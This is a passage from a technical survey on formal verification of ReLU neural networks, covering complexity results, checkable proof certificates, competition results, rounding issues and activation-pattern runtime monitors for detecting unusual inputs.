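Stargalla and colleagues also study an easier question, whether a network has more than one linear region. For one hidden layer, a program can answer this quickly by checking whether all slope changes cancel, as in the equality test from the previous section. With two hidden layers, the question is already NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic formula into a network that is zero everywhere except in tiny cubes around the 0–1 points that satisfy the formula. If no point satisfies it, the network is zero everywhere and has a single linear region.

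Estimating the number of linear regions is also hard. With three or more hidden layers, the network can be adjusted so that it has one linear region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ᵈ + 1 otherwise. Any fast algorithm whose estimate is always within a factor smaller than 2ᵈ + 1 would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. For two hidden layers, the proof uses the sum of k copies of a network, each with its own inputs. If the original has R linear regions, the sum has Rᵏ, so a difference between 1 and 2 regions becomes a difference between 1 and 2ᵏ. For one hidden layer, it is an open question whether a fast algorithm can give a good estimate.

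Verification doesn't require counting the regions, so a particular network may still have a short branch-and-bound proof.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some published bounds are more precise than NP-hardness and state how long an algorithm must take. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to which every algorithm for 3-SAT with m variables needs time at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, gives the new algorithm's running time as

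2^O(m log log m / √log m) × a polynomial in the size of the formula.

The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of m. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with its own algorithm. Both algorithms also count the solutions.

In a paper finished in September 2026, Froese and colleagues used ETH to conclude that listing all regions is essentially optimal, because for a fixed depth the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. This conclusion has lost its support, as has a bound by Stargalla and colleagues. The table separates these results from those based on other assumptions.

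| Result | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm finds violations, even with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No polynomial-time algorithm tells one linear region from several, with two hidden layers | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| Verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs | W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable | assumption still open |
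| For fixed depth, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d | ETH | unsupported |
| Telling one linear region from several takes exponential time in d, with two hidden layers | ETH | unsupported |

ETH implies the assumption about W[1]-hard problems, so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for that assumption but does not show that it is false.

The reductions remain valid, so a verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than the number of inputs would still give an equally surprising algorithm for cliques. ETH was the reason to believe that no such algorithm exists, but refuting ETH doesn't produce one.

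The new 3-SAT algorithm does not provide a fast verifier either. Using it would require translating the network and the property into a formula that represents the digits of every weighted sum. Such a formula can have far more variables than the network has unstable neurons, so even a subexponential algorithm could take longer than trying every activation pattern. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

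### Proofs that someone else can check

A reported violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the counterexample, which the organizers of the verification competition do when tools disagree. A verifier's claim that no violation exists is harder to check because it depends on thousands of lines of code and possibly millions of subproblems.

Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers support each step with a certificate, a list of multipliers that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a subproblem consists of linear inequalities, one of which states that the property fails. If the inequalities contradict one another, some non-negative multiples of them add up to an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. This is Farkas's lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities. The following multipliers settle the subproblem of the example in which h1 is inactive:

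| Inequality | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| h1 ≤ 0 | h1 is inactive | 1 |
| h2 − x1/2 + x2/2 ≤ 1 | triangle for h2 | 1 |
| x1 ≤ 1 | input box | 1/2 |
| −x2 ≤ 1 | input box | 1/2 |
| −h1 − h2 ≤ −2.5 | the property fails | 1 |

All variables on the left cancel, and the right side sums to 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 2.5 = −0.5. No input can satisfy 0 ≤ −0.5, so this subproblem contains no violation.

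The checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel exactly and that the right side is negative. It calculates with fractions, so it makes no rounding errors. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. A similar certificate proves that one inequality follows from others. For example, adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 proves that the pre-activation of h1 is at most 2, a bound the triangle relaxation needs. Gokavarapu proves that every contradictory system with k variables has a certificate with at most k + 1 nonzero multipliers. The contradictory system in the example has four variables, and its certificate uses five.

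Besides valid certificates for individual steps, a complete proof needs a check that the subproblems cover every case and a check that the inequalities describe the right network and property. Gokavarapu's two checkers do neither. The number of subproblems can also be exponential. If every true property had a complete proof of polynomial length that a program could check quickly, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

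The proposal demonstrates the idea on hand-worked examples with one or two neurons. In the main example, the neurons ReLU(x1 − 3/4) and ReLU(x2 − 3/4) receive inputs between 0 and 1, and a valid certificate proves that their outputs add up to at most 1/2. A second certificate is supposed to show that the sum can't reach 7/12. Its multipliers are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, which leave −x1/4 − x2/4 uncancelled, so Gokavarapu's checker would reject it. Changing the two zeros to 1/4 fixes it. The claim is true despite the mistake, but the mistake shows that even a five-number certificate should go through the checker.

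Gokavarapu reports no experiments, so we don't know how much computation the method would need in a real verifier. Most verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, and even a tiny error in one multiplier can leave a variable uncancelled. A program would have to convert the rounded multipliers into exact fractions that still form a valid certificate, possibly for millions of subproblems. The certificates also apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, but the network in use rounds its calculations.

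## What verifiers can prove today

Verifiers can now settle almost every standard test problem about small controllers, and many about image classifiers with millions of parameters. The proofs for image classifiers usually cover only tiny changes to individual images. Proving that a controller keeps a machine safe over time is harder, because errors in the bounds accumulate. Every proof also requires someone to state precisely what the network must do.

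### The verification competition

Every year, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs competing verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the latest round, held in Lisbon in July 2026. The figures below are for the 2025 round and come from Kaulen and colleagues.

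Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 for an unsolved instance. The organizers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, allow at most six hours per benchmark, and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. In 2025 there were 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones, which don't count toward the ranking.

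The organizers scored the results twice. Under the strict scoring, they accepted a counterexample only if the network violated the property when they ran it on that input themselves. Under the tolerant scoring, they also accepted counterexamples whose outputs missed a violation by up to one millionth.

| Tool | Score, strict | Score, tolerant | Benchmarks entered | Instances solved, strict | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, tolerant |
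|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 16 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 16 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 15 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 14 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 15 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 11 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 9 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the 2,699 regular instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Its team also proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, and most of its lead comes from those. On the other 12, the strict scoring gives α,β-CROWN 1,199 points and NeuralSAT 1,178. The star-set tool nnenum came sixth partly because it skipped five benchmarks. It solved every ACAS Xu instance without a graphics processor and made no errors.

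### False proofs

A sound method can still produce a false proof if its implementation has a bug. SoundnessBench, one of the regular benchmarks, tests for this with 50 instances that each contain a violation designed to be hard to find. NeuralSAT wrongly reported that the property held in 12 instances, and CORA did so in 18. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 violations.

The strict scoring nevertheless gave NeuralSAT and CORA points for these false proofs. On CIFAR100, a benchmark of 200 instances, it also credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 violations. That makes 219 answers, so at least 19 must be wrong. NeuralSAT and PyRAT each found 25 violations there too, so the errors are probably NNV's. The tolerant scoring penalized exactly 19 of NNV's proofs and all the false proofs on SoundnessBench, which makes it more credible than the strict scoring. One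 of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

Ordinary testing can miss many violations. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, refines the most extreme ones, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, α,β-CROWN found 647 violations and SobolBox found 215. Under the tolerant scoring, SobolBox wrongly reported that a property held in at least 382 cases.

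Checkable proofs would expose such errors, and Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require them. One obstacle is the size of the proofs, which Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026) reduce in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* by removing steps that the conclusion doesn't need. Their best algorithm shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification takes 7% to 20% longer.

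### Rounding in the program that runs

Even a correct proof can fail for the deployed network, because most proofs are about real numbers and computers round. Take the one-neuron network

y = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸, with x between 1 and 3.

In exact arithmetic y = x, so a verifier can prove y ≥ 1. But a program that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers outputs 0 for all these inputs, because neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart and the program rounds x + 10⁸ back to 10⁸.

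The order of additions also matters. A program that adds 10⁸, x and −10⁸ in this order gets 0, but it gets x if it adds the two large numbers first. Different processors add in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines. Ordinary networks have much smaller weights, which make the errors much smaller too. Still, in 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and not on another, so they introduced the tolerant scoring.

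One remedy is to prove a stronger property. If rounding can change the output by at most δ, a proof of y ≤ t − δ in exact arithmetic guarantees y ≤ t for the running program. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, y ≤ 2.5 leaves a margin of 0.5, while y ≤ 2 leaves none because the output is exactly 2 at (1, 1). The bound δ must hold for every order in which the hardware might do the additions.

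The verifier must also account for rounding errors in its own calculations. It can round every upper bound up and every lower bound down, so that no bound becomes too tight. PyRAT's developers state that their bounds are sound in floating-point arithmetic, but the deployed program still needs a margin for its own rounding errors.

### Network size, input set and property

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on ten of the 2025 benchmarks.

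| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Collision-avoidance advice obeys given rules | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a given number | 15 | 17 | 100% |
| Collins RUL | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Forecast of a part's remaining life is stable, or moves in the right direction | 39 | 23 | 100% |
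| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 17 | 1 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | Label survives a tiny camera movement | 94 | 5 | 99% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Label survives small changes | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| CORA | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | Label survives small changes | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000 to 625,000 | 5 to about 3,000 | Older properties, on networks altered to be harder | 151 | 20 | 77.7% |
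| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives small changes, for two small transformers | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |

How hard a network is to verify depends more on how many of its neurons are unstable on the input set than on how many parameters it has. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the networks in the ViT benchmark, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 instances. A small input set leaves most neurons stable even in a very large network, and some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel vary. The Collins networks, which predict when an aircraft part will wear out, have at least 400 inputs, but their robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of them.

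A high share can also reflect a weak property. In MetaRoom, for example, the camera moves by only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. But the shares for CIFAR100, TinyImageNet and ViT understate what verifiers can do, because these benchmarks exclude images that simple bound propagation can verify.

ReluSplitter shows that two networks can compute the same function and still differ greatly in difficulty. It rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable. To see why this hurts, suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 0.2 and 1.4, so the neuron is always active and outputs z. The expression

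ReLU(z − 0.8) − ReLU(0.8 − z) + 0.8

also equals z, but both of its neurons change state at z = 0.8. At that point the triangle relaxation now allows an output of 1.1 instead of 0.8. On this benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, PyRAT solved 35% of the instances and nnenum 11%. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the activation regions and not only on the linear regions.

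Theoretical hardness doesn't make every instance hard. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random logic formulas with up to 100 variables as networks with one hidden layer, much like the construction in the previous section. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100.

On large networks, a verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) proposes splitting the verification into smaller problems. For a network cut in two, a verifier could first prove that the outputs of the first part always lie in some set, then prove the property for the second part on that set. The set has to be large enough for the first proof to succeed and small enough for the second, so the method refines its guesses repeatedly.

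### Controllers in a loop

A controller's output changes the state of a machine, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. To prove a property over several seconds, a verifier computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the machine can reach. Each set is slightly too large, and the excess can grow with every step.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 such systems. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than many networks in VNN-COMP. Several problems are still difficult:

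- A drone with 12 state variables has to reach a given altitude range within five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to controllers, cut the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after making each side of the starting set 100 times shorter.
- A cart has to balance a pole, with a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 steps. CORA proved the property for a starting set whose sides were 40% of the required length. That is less than 3% of the required volume, and no tool managed the full set.
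- A docking spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but no tool could prove it for the full starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit, since the controller and the equations of motion are fairly simple.

The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones. Some proofs became faster; for example, JuliaReach's proof for a double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

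The result also depends on how the verifier models the machine. In the single-pendulum problem, the pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onward. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes the controller updates continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the property.

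### Stability proofs from regions

For some questions about controllers, an explicit list of regions works better than general branch and bound. A system is asymptotically stable at a resting point if, when it starts nearby, it stays close and eventually returns to that point. One can prove this without following the system step by step if one finds a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough and colleagues train a ReLU network to serve as V and check these conditions in each activation region.

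One of their examples is a system in which x1 changes at the rate −x1 + x1x2 and x2 changes at the rate −x2. No polynomial is a Lyapunov function for this system. A simple candidate that a ReLU network can compute is

V = |x1| + |x2| = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2).

Its regions are the four quadrants of the plane. Where both inputs are positive, V = x1 + x2, so V changes at the rate

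(−x1 + x1x2) − x2 = x1(x2 − 1) − x2.

If neither input exceeds 1, this rate is negative everywhere except at the origin. The same holds in the other quadrants, so V proves stability on the square between −1 and 1. The proof fails on a square large enough to include (3, 2), where the rate is +1.

Hyperlyve adds such counterexamples to the training data, retrains V and repeats the check until no region fails. In the paper's example, a candidate with eight neurons has 16 regions on the square from −10 to 10, and 10 of them fail.

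The regions simplify both checks because V is affine on each one. The program only has to evaluate V at a region's corners to bound its value. V's slope is constant within the region, so the only nonlinear part of its rate of change is the system's own equations, which Hyperlyve bounds with a small branch-and-bound search. A general verifier that treats the whole domain at once has to bound V and the equations together, which makes the bounds looser and requires many more splits.

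In their own comparisons, Yarbrough and colleagues report speedups of about ten times over leading branch-and-bound verifiers, and stability proofs for systems that those verifiers could not handle. The method suits systems with few state variables, because the number of regions and corners grows quickly with dimension. The two Lyapunov networks in the earlier speed comparison have three and six inputs. The researchers also prove that the verification problem is coNP-complete, so some networks will probably be hard for any method.

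General verifiers can also prove stability in some cases. In one of the extended VNN-COMP benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 instances on the stability of a drone with six state variables, proving 68 and refuting 12. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the proofs apply to the approximation, whereas Hyperlyve works with the exact equations.

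### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can reduce the number of unstable neurons. Interval-bound training calculates interval bounds for a box around each training example and adjusts the weights to make even the worst output within those bounds correct. Loose bounds make this worst output worse, so training pushes the weights toward values that keep the bounds tight. Enlarging the regions around training points, as Croce and colleagues propose, has a similar effect, because an input set inside a single region needs no splitting.

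The ARCH-COMP report compares two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Both have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other was trained using whole sets of possible states instead of single states.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
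| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no proof | 33 s |

Making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. A network that must keep its neurons stable around every training example can bend only in the gaps between the examples, so it may not fit complicated data as well. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark give a rough idea of the accuracy of networks trained with verification in mind. Their designers trained both on attacked images and added a small interval-bound penalty for one. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the network with the penalty is 62.2% accurate and the other 59.8%, while good ordinary classifiers exceed 90%. Much of the gap with ordinary classifiers may come from the transformers' small size, since their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible. The two transformers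 also differ in architecture, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

### What a proof of local robustness covers

A proof of local robustness guarantees that a classifier gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of one particular image. In the ViT benchmark, each colour value may change by up to 1/255, one brightness step. This box fills about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images. Almost all possible images are visual noise, so the fraction doesn't measure safety. But even a passing shadow or a one-pixel camera shift usually takes a photograph out of the box.

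The guarantee is useful against an attacker who can make only tiny changes to a known image. It doesn't cover new photographs, and a few hundred such proofs are more like a careful test on a sample than a proof about the whole classifier. Many classifiers don't even have the property. In a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found violations in 43 of 45 instances and proved none.

Proofs about controllers can cover many more of the situations that matter, because a few numbers fully describe each one. The cersyve benchmark contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each property has to hold for every state in a bounded region, not just near some examples. α,β-CROWN proved six of these properties and refuted six others.

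To get similar coverage for images, some researchers describe the input set with a generative network. In one benchmark, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, including its distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier proves that this estimate is close to the distance given to the generator for whole ranges of the five numbers. This covers far more varied pictures than a box around one image, but only pictures the generator can make. If the generator draws the vehicle too close and the second network still reports the distance the generator was given, the proof succeeds even though the estimate is wrong for that picture.

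### When no one can write the property down

In the competition's format, a property is a combination of inequalities on the inputs and outputs. Engineers can often express more by building the condition into the network. One benchmark does this for a network that plans the flows in a power grid. Its extra layers calculate how far the plan violates the laws of physics and the limits of the equipment, which is possible because these violations can be written as equations. The verifier then only has to bound the output of those layers.

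No one has such equations for harmful advice or deception. The safeNLP benchmark addresses one of the easier cases, a chatbot that has to recognize when a user asks whether it is human. The designers reword such a question many times, using typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. A language model turns each version into a vector, and the designers draw the smallest box that contains all the vectors. The property to verify is that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons recognizes every point in the box as such a question. Of 1,080 properties, some of them about medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 433 and refuted the other 647.

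Neither answer applies directly to conversations. Most points in a box aren't the vector of any sentence, so a violation may not correspond to anything a user could type. A proof covers only rewordings whose vectors fall inside the box, so it may miss an unusual phrasing. It also doesn't cover the language model that produces the vectors or the chatbot's reply.

A second network, the judge, could label outputs as safe or unsafe. The property would then be an inequality on the judge's score, which a verifier can handle in principle. A proof would guarantee that the judge labels no output unsafe, so its value for safety would depend on the judge's accuracy, including on unusual outputs that no one has tested.

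## Detecting unusual inputs from activation patterns

A formal proof covers a set of inputs that someone described in advance, but a network in use may also receive inputs that nobody anticipated. A runtime monitor checks each input as it arrives and raises an alarm if the input's activation pattern is unlike those from training. On image benchmarks, the best monitors that build on this idea compete well with other detectors. They can still flag a harmless input because it is unfamiliar, or miss a harmful one that resembles the training data.

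### A record of familiar patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, proposed the basic monitor for image classifiers. After training, they run the training images through the network and record which neurons of one late layer are active. They keep a separate record for each class and include only images that the network classifies correctly. When the network classifies a new image, the monitor raises an alarm if the image's pattern is missing from the record of the predicted class.

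Suppose the two-neuron example from the first section has a single class and all its training inputs have x1 > 0. The two pre-activations, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, add up to 2x1, so at least one of them is positive. The record therefore contains the patterns 11, 10 and 01, but not 00. The monitor raises an alarm at (−1, 0), where both neurons are inactive. It accepts (100, 0), where both are active, even if no training input was larger than 2. It also accepts (−1, 5), which has the recorded pattern 10 although x1 is negative.

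### Tolerance

Many ordinary inputs also produce new patterns, so requiring an exact match is often too strict. Cheng and colleagues accept any pattern within a Hamming distance γ of a recorded one, meaning that the two differ in the states of at most γ neurons. In the example, even γ = 1 makes the monitor useless, because 00 differs from 10 in only one neuron, so every possible pattern passes.

Larger layers have more possible activation patterns. The table shows the results for an MNIST network with 40 monitored neurons. The counts are calculated from the published percentages for 10,000 images, 119 of which the network misclassified.

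| Tolerance γ | Alarms | Alarms on wrong predictions | Share of errors caught | Share of correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

At γ = 2, about one in three alarms is for a wrong prediction, compared with about one in 84 images overall. But the monitor raises no alarm for 100 of the 119 errors, so most errors occur on familiar patterns.

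For a traffic-sign network, Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class. The share of images that raised an alarm fell from 33% at γ = 0 to 4.6% at γ = 3, where 55% of the alarms were for wrong predictions. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 240 images, in which case the 55% would be 6 of 11 alarms. Both experiments used ordinary test images, so they measure how well the monitor detects mistakes, not how well it detects unfamiliar kinds of input.

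### Storage and choice of layer

Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that a program reads by checking one neuron's state at a time. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the graph contains. To raise the tolerance by one, the program lets each neuron in turn take either state. The pattern 001, for example, becomes –01, 0–1 and 00–, which together cover every pattern within distance 1.

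The graph can become very large. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons, and *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) reports running out of 8 gigabytes of memory on a layer of 84 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the class score, measured by its gradient. In the traffic-sign network, they kept a quarter of the 84 neurons.

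A monitor that recorded the state of every neuron in a deep network would raise an alarm for almost every input. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) notes that test inputs overwhelmingly have patterns that no training input produced. This is unsurprising, since the 60,000 MNIST training images can produce at most 60,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns in a single layer of 100 neurons. Patterns repeat more often in a late layer, where neurons tend to respond to features shared by images of the same class, but earlier layers may already have discarded whatever made an input unusual. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the methods it presents give little guidance on which layer to monitor.

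### High confidence far from the data

The monitor accepts (100, 0) because the right wedge is unbounded. Unbounded regions also make a classifier's own confidence unreliable. Most classifiers turn their class scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function,

probability of class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)),

and the highest probability serves as the network's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* proves that this confidence approaches 1 along almost every straight line that leads away from the origin.

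To see why, take a direction x and look at the points αx as α grows. From some α onward the line stays in one region, because regions are convex and there are only finitely many of them. In that region, the score of class k is αV_k x + a_k, where V_k is a row of the local affine map's matrix. The lead of class k over class j is therefore

α(V_k − V_j)x + (a_k − a_j).

If class k has the largest V_k x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two rows of the matrix are identical, so ties occur only in exceptional directions.

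Suppose that in the example y is the score of class A and that class B always scores 1. The confidence in A is 73% at (1, 0), 99.3% at (3, 0), and within about 10⁻⁸⁶ of 1 at (100, 0). In the left wedge both scores are constant, so the confidence in B stays at 73% however far away the input is. The theorem doesn't apply there because the two rows are identical.

The activation pattern also stops changing once the line has entered its last region, so a pattern monitor that accepts one input there accepts every input farther along the line. Low local complexity doesn't show that an input is familiar either, since the nearest region boundary to (100, 0) is about 71 away.

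Dividing all scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem, because the leads still grow. A network whose neurons respond less the farther an input is from the training points does become undecided far away. The theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have limits, but overconfidence occurs within those limits too. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of clothing images, and it tended to give images of a fourth class probabilities as extreme as those for the known classes.

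### Recording ranges of values

Henzinger and colleagues use the range of each neuron's output instead of its on–off state. They divide the training examples of each class into clusters and record the smallest and largest output of each neuron within each cluster. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor accepts a new input if its neuron outputs lie in any box of the predicted class. Storing a box for n neurons takes 2n numbers, regardless of the size of the training set. Checking 10,000 MNIST images took 2 seconds with four monitored layers, compared with 17 seconds for an on–off monitor with one layer.

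Suppose the example's training inputs have x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. Both hidden neurons then output values between 0 and 3. At (100, 0) both output 100, so the box monitor flags the input, which the pattern monitor missed. At (−1, 0) both output 0, which is within each range, so the box monitor accepts an input that the pattern monitor rejects. This happens because the box monitor does not record that the two neurons were never inactive together in training.

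*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of record. For fully connected ReLU networks, the method groups training examples whose patterns are close in Hamming distance, then fits a box to the pre-activations of each group. With one group per pattern in the example, this monitor rejects both inputs. The pre-activations at (100, 0) are far above 3, and those at (−1, 0) are both negative, while every box requires at least one positive pre-activation.

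Yahiaoui and colleagues also describe the accepted inputs geometrically. Within one activation region, each range gives two linear inequalities on the input, so the accepted inputs form a polyhedron. If the monitor includes the first layer and that layer's pre-activations determine the input, every such polyhedron is bounded. The monitor then rejects all sufficiently distant inputs, which isn't guaranteed when it records only whether each neuron is on or off.

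A box monitor also needs a tolerance. In one MNIST experiment by Henzinger and colleagues, enlarging the boxes by about 9% removed all false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* describes a monitor that selects neurons whose pre-activations always have the same sign for a class, and raises an alarm if too many of them leave their usual range. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also records patterns from misclassified examples, which lets the monitor return "uncertain" as a third verdict. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) mentions that an on–off monitor can divide a neuron's values at their average instead of at zero.

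A monitor can also check several layers and accept an input only if it passes the check at every layer. In Henzinger and colleagues' MNIST experiments, each additional layer mainly added correct alarms. The benefit was greatest when the network had been trained on only a few of the ten digits, so most test images showed digits it had not been trained on.

### Detection and false-alarm rates in 2026

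Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their monitor on OpenOOD, a benchmark that tests a trained classifier on images from other datasets. Some of these images are very different from the training images, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs, and others are similar photographs of classes that weren't in the training data.

Convolutional networks apply the same filter at every position in an image, so the researchers summarize each filter instead of recording every neuron. They record the share of positions where the filter's pre-activation is positive, and the smallest and largest pre-activation. They also include the last hidden layer. For each box, they count the recorded quantities that fall outside its ranges, and the input's score is the lowest count. The version in the table averages this score over the classes, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities.

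The table gives the percentage of ordinary images that each method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones. "Far" unusual images are very different from the ordinary ones, and "near" unusual images are similar to them.

| Method | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 near | ImageNet far | ImageNet near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own confidence | 31.7 | 48.2 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 51.5 | 65.7 |
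| Distance to class averages (Mahalanobis) | 32.2 | 49.9 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 62.9 | 85.5 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 24.3 | 34.0 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 34.1 | 70.9 |
| SCALE (rescales activations) | – | – | – | – | 16.5 | 59.8 |
| Boxes | 20.1 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 58.2 | 22.4 | 66.2 |

The box monitor is clearly better than the two distance methods at detecting images that are very different from the training images. Its advantage is small or absent on images similar to the training images, and for CIFAR-100 the network's confidence works better. SCALE has the lowest false-alarm rates on ImageNet.

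These false-alarm rates are all high for practical use. If one image in 10,000 is unusual, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 20% raises about 2,000 false alarms for every unusual image it catches. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unusual images.

Further experiments test the effects of layers and features separately. They use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. For CIFAR-100, adding three stages of earlier layers to the last hidden layer raised the AUROC on very different images from 83.5% to 90.0%, but lowered it on similar images from 79.6% to 77.1%. The best choice of layers therefore depends on which unusual inputs one expects.

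Of the recorded quantities, the share of active positions is closest to an activation pattern. Used alone, it gave the best result of all for very different images on CIFAR-10 (95.8%) and the worst for similar images on CIFAR-100 (72.1%). On–off states seem more reliable for detecting very different images than for detecting images from a new but similar class.

The boxes also work without activation patterns. On two image transformers, Yahiaoui and colleagues used only the last block's outputs to group the examples and fit the boxes. For similar images, the AUROC was 82.3% and 83.0%, compared with at most 80.1% and 79.0% for the other methods. So at least part of the method's success comes from the boxes rather than the regions of a ReLU network.

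### Predicting errors from nearby regions

Ji and colleagues use regions to predict whether the network's answer is wrong. The obvious approach is to look at the training examples in the same region. If there are Nᵢ of them, a standard bound limits the region's true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

error rate on those examples + √(ln(2/δ) / 2Nᵢ).

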